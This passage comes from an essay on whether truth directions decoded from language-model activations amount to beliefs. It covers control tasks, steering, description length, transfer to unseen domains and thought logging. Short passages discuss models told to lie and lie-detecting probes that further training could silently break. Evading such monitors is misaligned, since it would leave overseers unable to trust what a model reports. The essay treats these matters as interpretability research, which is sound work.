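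Their reasons support use more strongly than uniformity. They derive the use requirement from a core feature of standard accounts of belief, that beliefs guide action, but defend uniformity on pragmatic grounds. They also write that a representation "that plays no belief-like role would not be useful" in the way they want. By that standard, a general direction that doesn't influence the output is not a candidate for belief, however well a probe can read it. Friedman and Duede would probably agree, since they argue that matching internal features to beliefs is too fragile unless behaviour supports the match.

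If researchers gave priority to use, they would have a separate representation for each domain. They could try to restore uniformity with a rule that identifies the domain of a statement and applies the matching direction. But they would have directions only for domains they had already studied, and the main reason for wanting uniformity was to handle new ones.

The order of priority could be different for monitoring a model. Ying's team suggest that general directions may be good enough for detecting falsehoods even if they are no good for steering. But if the model's answers don't depend on a direction, further training could change it without changing them, and a probe that reads that direction would stop working without any outward sign. A direction that the model uses is less likely to change unnoticed, because the model's answers would probably change too.

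When the question is whether a state is a belief, evidence that the model uses the common truth direction should come before evidence that the direction transfers across domains. A researcher who only wants a detector can put transfer first.

### An experiment that could decide

A better test would make the model combine judgments from different domains. For example, researchers could give it "Paris is in France. 2 + 3 = 6." and ask whether both statements are true. The correct answer is no. They would push the activations at the end of the sum towards truth, along several directions in turn. The table gives the expected answers.

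| Direction of the push | If the model uses a common direction | If it uses separate directions |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Yes | No |
| Specific to arithmetic | No | Yes |
| Specific to cities | No | No |
| Random, same length | No | No |

Researchers should train the common direction on other domains, such as animals and chemistry. A direction trained on cities and arithmetic could contain signals specific to those subjects, which is the same problem as in the last row of the earlier steering table.

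Researchers can avoid choosing a value of α by copying part of an activation from one run of the model to another. Steele and colleagues (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, used this method to study how models keep what someone believes separate from what is true. They found the part of the activations that held the answer in one of these contexts, then replaced the same part in the other. Across three models, this moved the model's answer 87–95% of the way to the swapped-in answer, against a baseline of 3%. The models apparently stored the answer in the same form in both contexts and used a separate mechanism to select which answer to report.

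To test whether a model uses the common truth direction, researchers could copy the component along that direction from the end of a true statement about a city to the end of a false sum. If the model then treated the sum as true, it would be using a signal that means the same thing in both domains. The copied value would also fall within the model's normal range, whereas a shift of arbitrary size might produce a value outside it.

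A direction that only made the word "yes" more likely would pass this test too. Researchers could rule this out by repeating the experiment after telling the model to lie. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, but the two behave differently. A lying model would start by saying that both statements are true. If the push made it accept the sum as true, it should switch to "no", while an honest model should switch to "yes". A direction that only favoured "yes" would push both models toward "yes".

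Researchers would need to run the test at many layers. If the arithmetic direction changed the answer only at early layers and the common direction only at later ones, the model would be converting its judgments to a shared form before combining them, and the later representation could satisfy both the uniformity and use requirements. If the domain-specific directions changed the answer but the common direction did not at any layer, the case for separate beliefs in each domain would be much stronger.

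## What recoverability shows about content

Experiments with probes and steering can tell researchers which signals in a model separate true statements from false ones, and which of those signals affect its output. Whether the signals amount to beliefs is a further question, and it is tempting to settle it with one of three inferences:

- A decoder recovers some information from a state, so the state represents it.
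- One decoder works in every domain, so it reads a single attitude, belief.
- No common decoder works, so the model has no such content.

None of these holds as it stands, although other evidence can sometimes close the gap.

### From a successful decoder to a representation

The model may not use what a decoder recovers. For example, a truth direction may have no effect on the output. The decoder may also have worked out the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve everything in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Such a probe could add the numbers in "37 + 15 = 52" and classify the statement correctly even if the model had never computed the sum.

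Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Their probes had to label each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

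| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network do equally well on the real labels, but the large network also memorizes most of the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is therefore poor evidence that ELMo had learned the grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first.

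A researcher could build a similar control for statements about cities by choosing a random label for each city and giving it to every statement about that city, true or false. If a probe scored 98% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, memorizing cities could explain little of its success. If it scored 95% on the random labels, memorizing might explain nearly all of it.

The right control depends on what else a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct result. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, so that only position still predicts them. All 50 probes in the main analysis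 beat this control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since the activations may contain something that helps predict those labels. Its own method scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points less than on real ones, although another test in the same paper had indicated that the method was highly selective.

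Control tasks can show that the information a probe finds came from the model, but not which of several closely related properties it concerns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question. A probe that detected whether most people accept a statement would fail on random labels just as a truth probe would, so it would look equally selective. The review also treats low selectivity as inconclusive, which seems right.

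Transfer between domains guards against memorization by the probe even better than a control task does. A probe trained only on cities cannot have memorized facts about medicines, so if it works on medicines, the information must come from the model's activations. In this respect, evidence of uniformity supports inferring what a model represents from what a probe can decode.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise another obstacle by applying Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem to AI systems. Suppose that dogs usually cause a certain state in someone's brain, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or badly lit horse", and the person who takes the horse for a dog has made no mistake. To count this as an error, we need a reason to say that the state represents only dogs, and a list of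 its causes doesn't give us one.

A truth direction faces the same problem if popular errors also get high scores. We can't tell from the scores whether it represents truth with some errors or popularity with none. Landau and Keren try to settle this by looking at a state's function, including how later parts of the system use it. Chalmers distinguishes theories that base content on information, or what a state correlates with, from theories that base it on use, or what the state goes on to do. In his view, information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, while a state's use often fits several interpretations. Truth is more like addition than like a colour or an edge, so we need evidence of how the model uses what a decoder reads, as well as evidence that the decoder succeeds.

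### From one decoder everywhere to belief

Uniformity rules out properties that make sense only within one subject, but a decoder for "most people accept this" or "the user expects this answer" could work just as uniformly across subjects as a decoder for truth. The table shows where the three properties differ.

| Statement and setting | True | Widely accepted | Expected by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
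| "Paris is in France", after an ordinary question | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "2 + 3 = 6", after an ordinary question | No | No | No |
| "Napoleon was unusually short", after an ordinary question | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Paris is in France", after a request for a falsehood | Yes | Yes | No |

Testing in more domains mostly adds ordinary truths and falsehoods, which all three properties label the same way. Suppose that popular errors and unpopular truths make up 2% of the statements in each of ten domains. A perfect decoder for popular acceptance would then match the truth labels 98% of the time in all ten, and an eleventh domain of the same kind would give the same result. To separate the properties, researchers need cases where the labels differ. An instruction to be dishonest creates such a case. The jointly trained probe had to give truths a low score after that instruction, so it can't have been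 detecting plain truth.

Ying and colleagues' probes for fictional truths also worked on empirical facts. A direction that marks both kinds of truth represents something broader than belief about the actual world. It could represent whatever the model accepts within the story or subject at hand, which would include much supposition and pretence.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe that can only output "true" or "false" also can't distinguish rejecting a claim from having no view about it, as a believer would. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights. They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, along with statements containing invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model can't have learned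 anything about Staakess, so it should neither accept nor reject the claim.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let the usual two-way probes abstain by classifying a statement as "neither" unless exactly one of the labels "true" and "false" was plausible. These probes still often confidently labeled statements about the invented cities true or false. They then trained three separate probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither", and combined their scores into probabilities. The resulting classifier, which uses every token in the statement, was more accurate and transferred better between the three subjects.

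Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the directions for "true" and "false", and conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites. Opposite directions would have a cosine of about −1 and an effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions they span) close to 1. The measured cosine was well above −1, and the effective rank was 1.93.

This doesn't follow, because each probe had to separate its own class from both of the others. Suppose the average activations are (1, 0) for true statements, (−1, 0) for false ones and (0, 3) for those with invented names. True and false statements then differ only in the first number. But if each probe's direction runs from the average of the other two classes to its own, the direction for "true" is (1.5, −1.5) and the direction for "false" is (−1.5, −1.5). These are at right angles, so together they have rank 2. The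 second number enters both directions only because both probes also have to exclude the statements with invented names.

The evidence for a separate "neither" signal is better, but the signal might mark either the absence of a verdict or just an unfamiliar name. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that invented names are only a stand-in for real ignorance. A good test would use a claim about familiar things whose truth the model has no way to determine, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even.

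Evidence that a model uses a direction leaves the same kind of uncertainty. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered the models just before the end of a statement, for example after "The city of Riga is in", and compared the effect on the correct ending with the effect on a random sequence of the same length. Relative to the unexplained variation in the results, the difference was 0.439 for their "true" direction and 0.155 for a difference-of-means direction. But a direction that made any plausible country more likely would also favour "Latvia" over a random sequence. Comparing "Latvia" with "Estonia" would be a better test of whether the direction represents truth.

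### What happens when researchers redefine "true"

A related experiment changed the labels. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained the same kind of probe on 21 models to separate real-world truths from everything else, including falsehoods, invented names and statements from fiction. They then moved one group, such as the statements with invented names, into the "true" class and trained the probe again. Their measure of instability was the retraction rate:

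retraction rate = (truths accepted before but not after) / (truths accepted before)

If a probe accepted 500 truths at first and 490 of them after retraining, the rate would be 10/500, or 2%. Across the models, the median rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. The boundary around the real truths therefore hardly moved when "true" took on a new meaning.

The real truths were labeled "true" in both rounds of training, so any probe flexible enough to fit the new labels would keep accepting most of them, whether or not it had found the model's beliefs. If it also learned to accept the invented names, it would now detect something like "true or about an invented place". Two probes can therefore agree on at least 98% of the accepted truths about cities and still detect different properties. The low rates mainly show that the activations can support more than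 one definition of "true", and that the labels help determine which one the probe learns.

Dies and colleagues also tried to shift the models' own answers. They showed the models 100 statements from one group, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. After statements with invented names, the models stopped accepting a median of 51–53% of the true statements about cities that they had previously accepted. After statements from fiction, the figure was 17–27%. For true statements about the meanings of words, the figures were 49–67% after invented names and 29–34% after fiction.

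The contrast between 2% and over 50% does not show that the model's beliefs stay steady when its answers change. The retrained probes read activations from statements on their own, while the questions came after 100 unfamiliar claims, which could have changed the activations as well as the answers. To find out, researchers would have to apply the original probe, without retraining it, to activations from the long prompts. If the probe still classified as true the truths that the model now rejected, the answers would have changed without a matching change in the activations.

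### From no common decoder to no content

Researchers may fail to find a common decoder only because they haven't looked hard enough. But even if none exists, as in the invented model without the shared signal g, separate probes can still read truth for cities and for arithmetic, so the information is present in both. If the model also uses it, the lack of a common decoder is no reason to deny that the model has a view about where Paris is.

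To show that a model lacks a view on a subject, researchers would need to find that probes trained on that subject fail and that the model answers questions about it no better than chance. If a probe trained on other subjects fails to transfer to this one, that is instead evidence about how the model stores its views.

There is also a way to turn separate probes into a single procedure. A domain-switching decoder first identifies the subject of a statement and then applies the probe for that subject:

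- If the activation comes from a city statement, use the city probe.
- If it comes from a sum, use the arithmetic probe.
- Continue in the same way for every other subject with a probe of its own.

A model's activations usually make a statement's subject easy to identify, so if each subject has a working probe, a single decoder can identify the subject and apply the matching probe. If this decoder counts as one method, nearly every model that encodes truth at all meets the decoding part of the uniformity requirement. In the extreme case, each statement could be its own subject, and the decoder would be a list of answers.

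Excluding every decoder with more than one step would be too strict, though, because it would rule out the classifier in *Truth is Universal*, which adjusts for negation, and the kind of layer-selection rule that Herrmann and Levinstein would allow. The requirement therefore needs some limit on how complicated a decoder may be, and there are at least three candidates.

### Linearity as a limit

The simplest limit is to allow only linear probes. Hewitt and Liang found that these were more selective than the neural network probes. A linear probe also can't switch between separate rules, because it applies the same weights to every activation.

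A linear probe isn't always simple. If activations have 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can almost always fit any set of labels for 4,096 statements. Poulis and colleagues trained theirs on 1,116 statements. Such a probe could have fit even random labels on its training data, so only its accuracy on new statements is informative. One set of weights can also combine separate signals from many subjects, even if those signals have nothing in common.

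Requiring a linear probe also excludes some very simple methods. Suppose a model has a marker s that is 1 for statements about cities and −1 for statements about arithmetic, and a second number m that equals s for true statements and −s for false ones. Multiplying m by s gives 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, but no linear probe on s and m can separate the two.

The objection to a reversed sign was that researchers need labels to detect it. If the model set s predictably for new subjects too, researchers could read the sign from the activations, and the objection would no longer apply. A ban on nonlinear decoders would then exclude a method that achieved everything the requirement is meant to achieve.

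### Description length as a limit

Description length puts a price on complexity instead of forbidding it. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of statements when they already have the activations. One could send a decoder together with corrections for its mistakes, and the total cost in bits would be

cost = bits for the decoder + N × H(e)

where N is the number of statements, e is the decoder's error rate and H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the average cost per label of correcting its mistakes. A list of answers would be very expensive to send, so it would gain nothing from its perfect accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) applies this idea to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, and presents it as a way to avoid tuning a probe by hand until it becomes selective.

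Suppose that sending one direction takes 500 bits and sending a rule for identifying ten subjects takes 1,000. A decoder that switches among ten directions would then take 6,000 bits. Suppose also that this decoder is right 99% of the time, while a single common direction is right 95% of the time.

| Decoder | Cost for 10,000 statements | Cost for 100,000 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Common direction | 3,400 bits | 29,100 bits |
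| Switching decoder | 6,800 bits | 14,100 bits |

The common direction takes fewer bits for the small set and the switching decoder takes fewer for the large one, although the model is the same. So the total number of bits doesn't show whether a model is uniform, because it depends on how much data the researchers happen to have. How the total grows as they add subjects is more informative. For each new subject, the switching decoder needs another direction, which takes at least 500 bits, while the common direction stays the same.

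### Success on unseen domains

A third limit allows a decoder of any form but tests it on subjects that contributed no labels. Researchers fix every part of the decoder in advance, including the rule for choosing a layer or a sign, and then apply it to the new subject. A decoder that only lists answers fails, and so does a switching decoder with no suitable branch. If an existing branch works, the new subject shares its encoding with an old one, so the success is legitimate. A decoder that multiplies m by s also passes if the marker works for the new subject.

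This limit fits the purpose of the requirement best. A decoder that needs labels for each new subject cannot be used on questions nobody can answer, however short or linear it is. Description length can help choose between decoders before the test, since a decoder whose description grows with every subject is unlikely to pass. Linear probes are a sensible place to start, but there is no reason to make linearity a condition.

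The test still depends on what counts as a new domain. A decoder trained on nine countries would probably work on a tenth, and that would show very little. The unseen domains should also include new kinds of task, such as counting. Researchers have to reserve some domains for a single final test, because if they tried 100 useless decoders on 100 statements, half of them true, about three would reach 60% accuracy by luck. Reporting only the best would make it look as if something had transferred.

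### Recovering content as well as attitude

Even a decoder that passed all these tests would recover only part of a belief, because a truth direction marks that the model accepts something but not what it accepts. In an experiment, the researcher knows the content because they chose the sentence. When an agent is working, no one has chosen a sentence, so a high score halfway through a repair might mean that the agent accepts that a test failed, that a file is missing or that the user is in a hurry.

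Chalmers proposes a more ambitious aim called thought logging. A thought logger would use facts about a system's computation, and about its surroundings where they matter, to produce a running list of its attitudes and their contents. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning the game, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. A logger could instead record just the judgements active at the time, or just those that someone searches for.

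The log has to include whole propositions, not just concepts. As Chalmers points out, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Sparse autoencoders are better at finding concepts than propositions. Ordinary probes can detect a proposition, such as "this Othello square is black", but each probe has to be trained for what it detects, so probes can't reveal a proposition that nobody thought to look for. A model's written reasoning expresses whole propositions, but it often omits or misrepresents what influenced the answer.

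Chalmers sees a partial solution in 2024 work by Feng and colleagues. They trained one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries. A third probe matched names with countries, using a part of the activations where linked items have similar values. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy" from their parts. The method worked only for a small, artificial range of facts, but it didn't need a separate probe for each proposition.

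To log beliefs, researchers would also have to link each proposition to the right attitude. Suppose a model reads "Greg lives in Italy, but Anna thinks he lives in Spain." It has to represent both places while accepting only one as Greg's home. Researchers who decoded both propositions and one mark of acceptance would still need to establish which proposition the mark belonged to. With a uniform truth direction, they could use one attitude decoder for every proposition that the content decoder produced. Without it, they would need a different way of reading acceptance for each subject. In either case, they would still have to find the propositions and link each one to its attitude.

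Some of the content may not be in the activations. Many philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. Someone there could be just like a person on Earth in the relevant inner respects but have thoughts about the other liquid. If the same holds for language models, two copies with identical activations could have beliefs with different contents, and no decoder that read only the activations could tell them apart. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings where possible, or settling for a description such as "the clear liquid around here". That description would usually be enough to predict what an agent is about to do.
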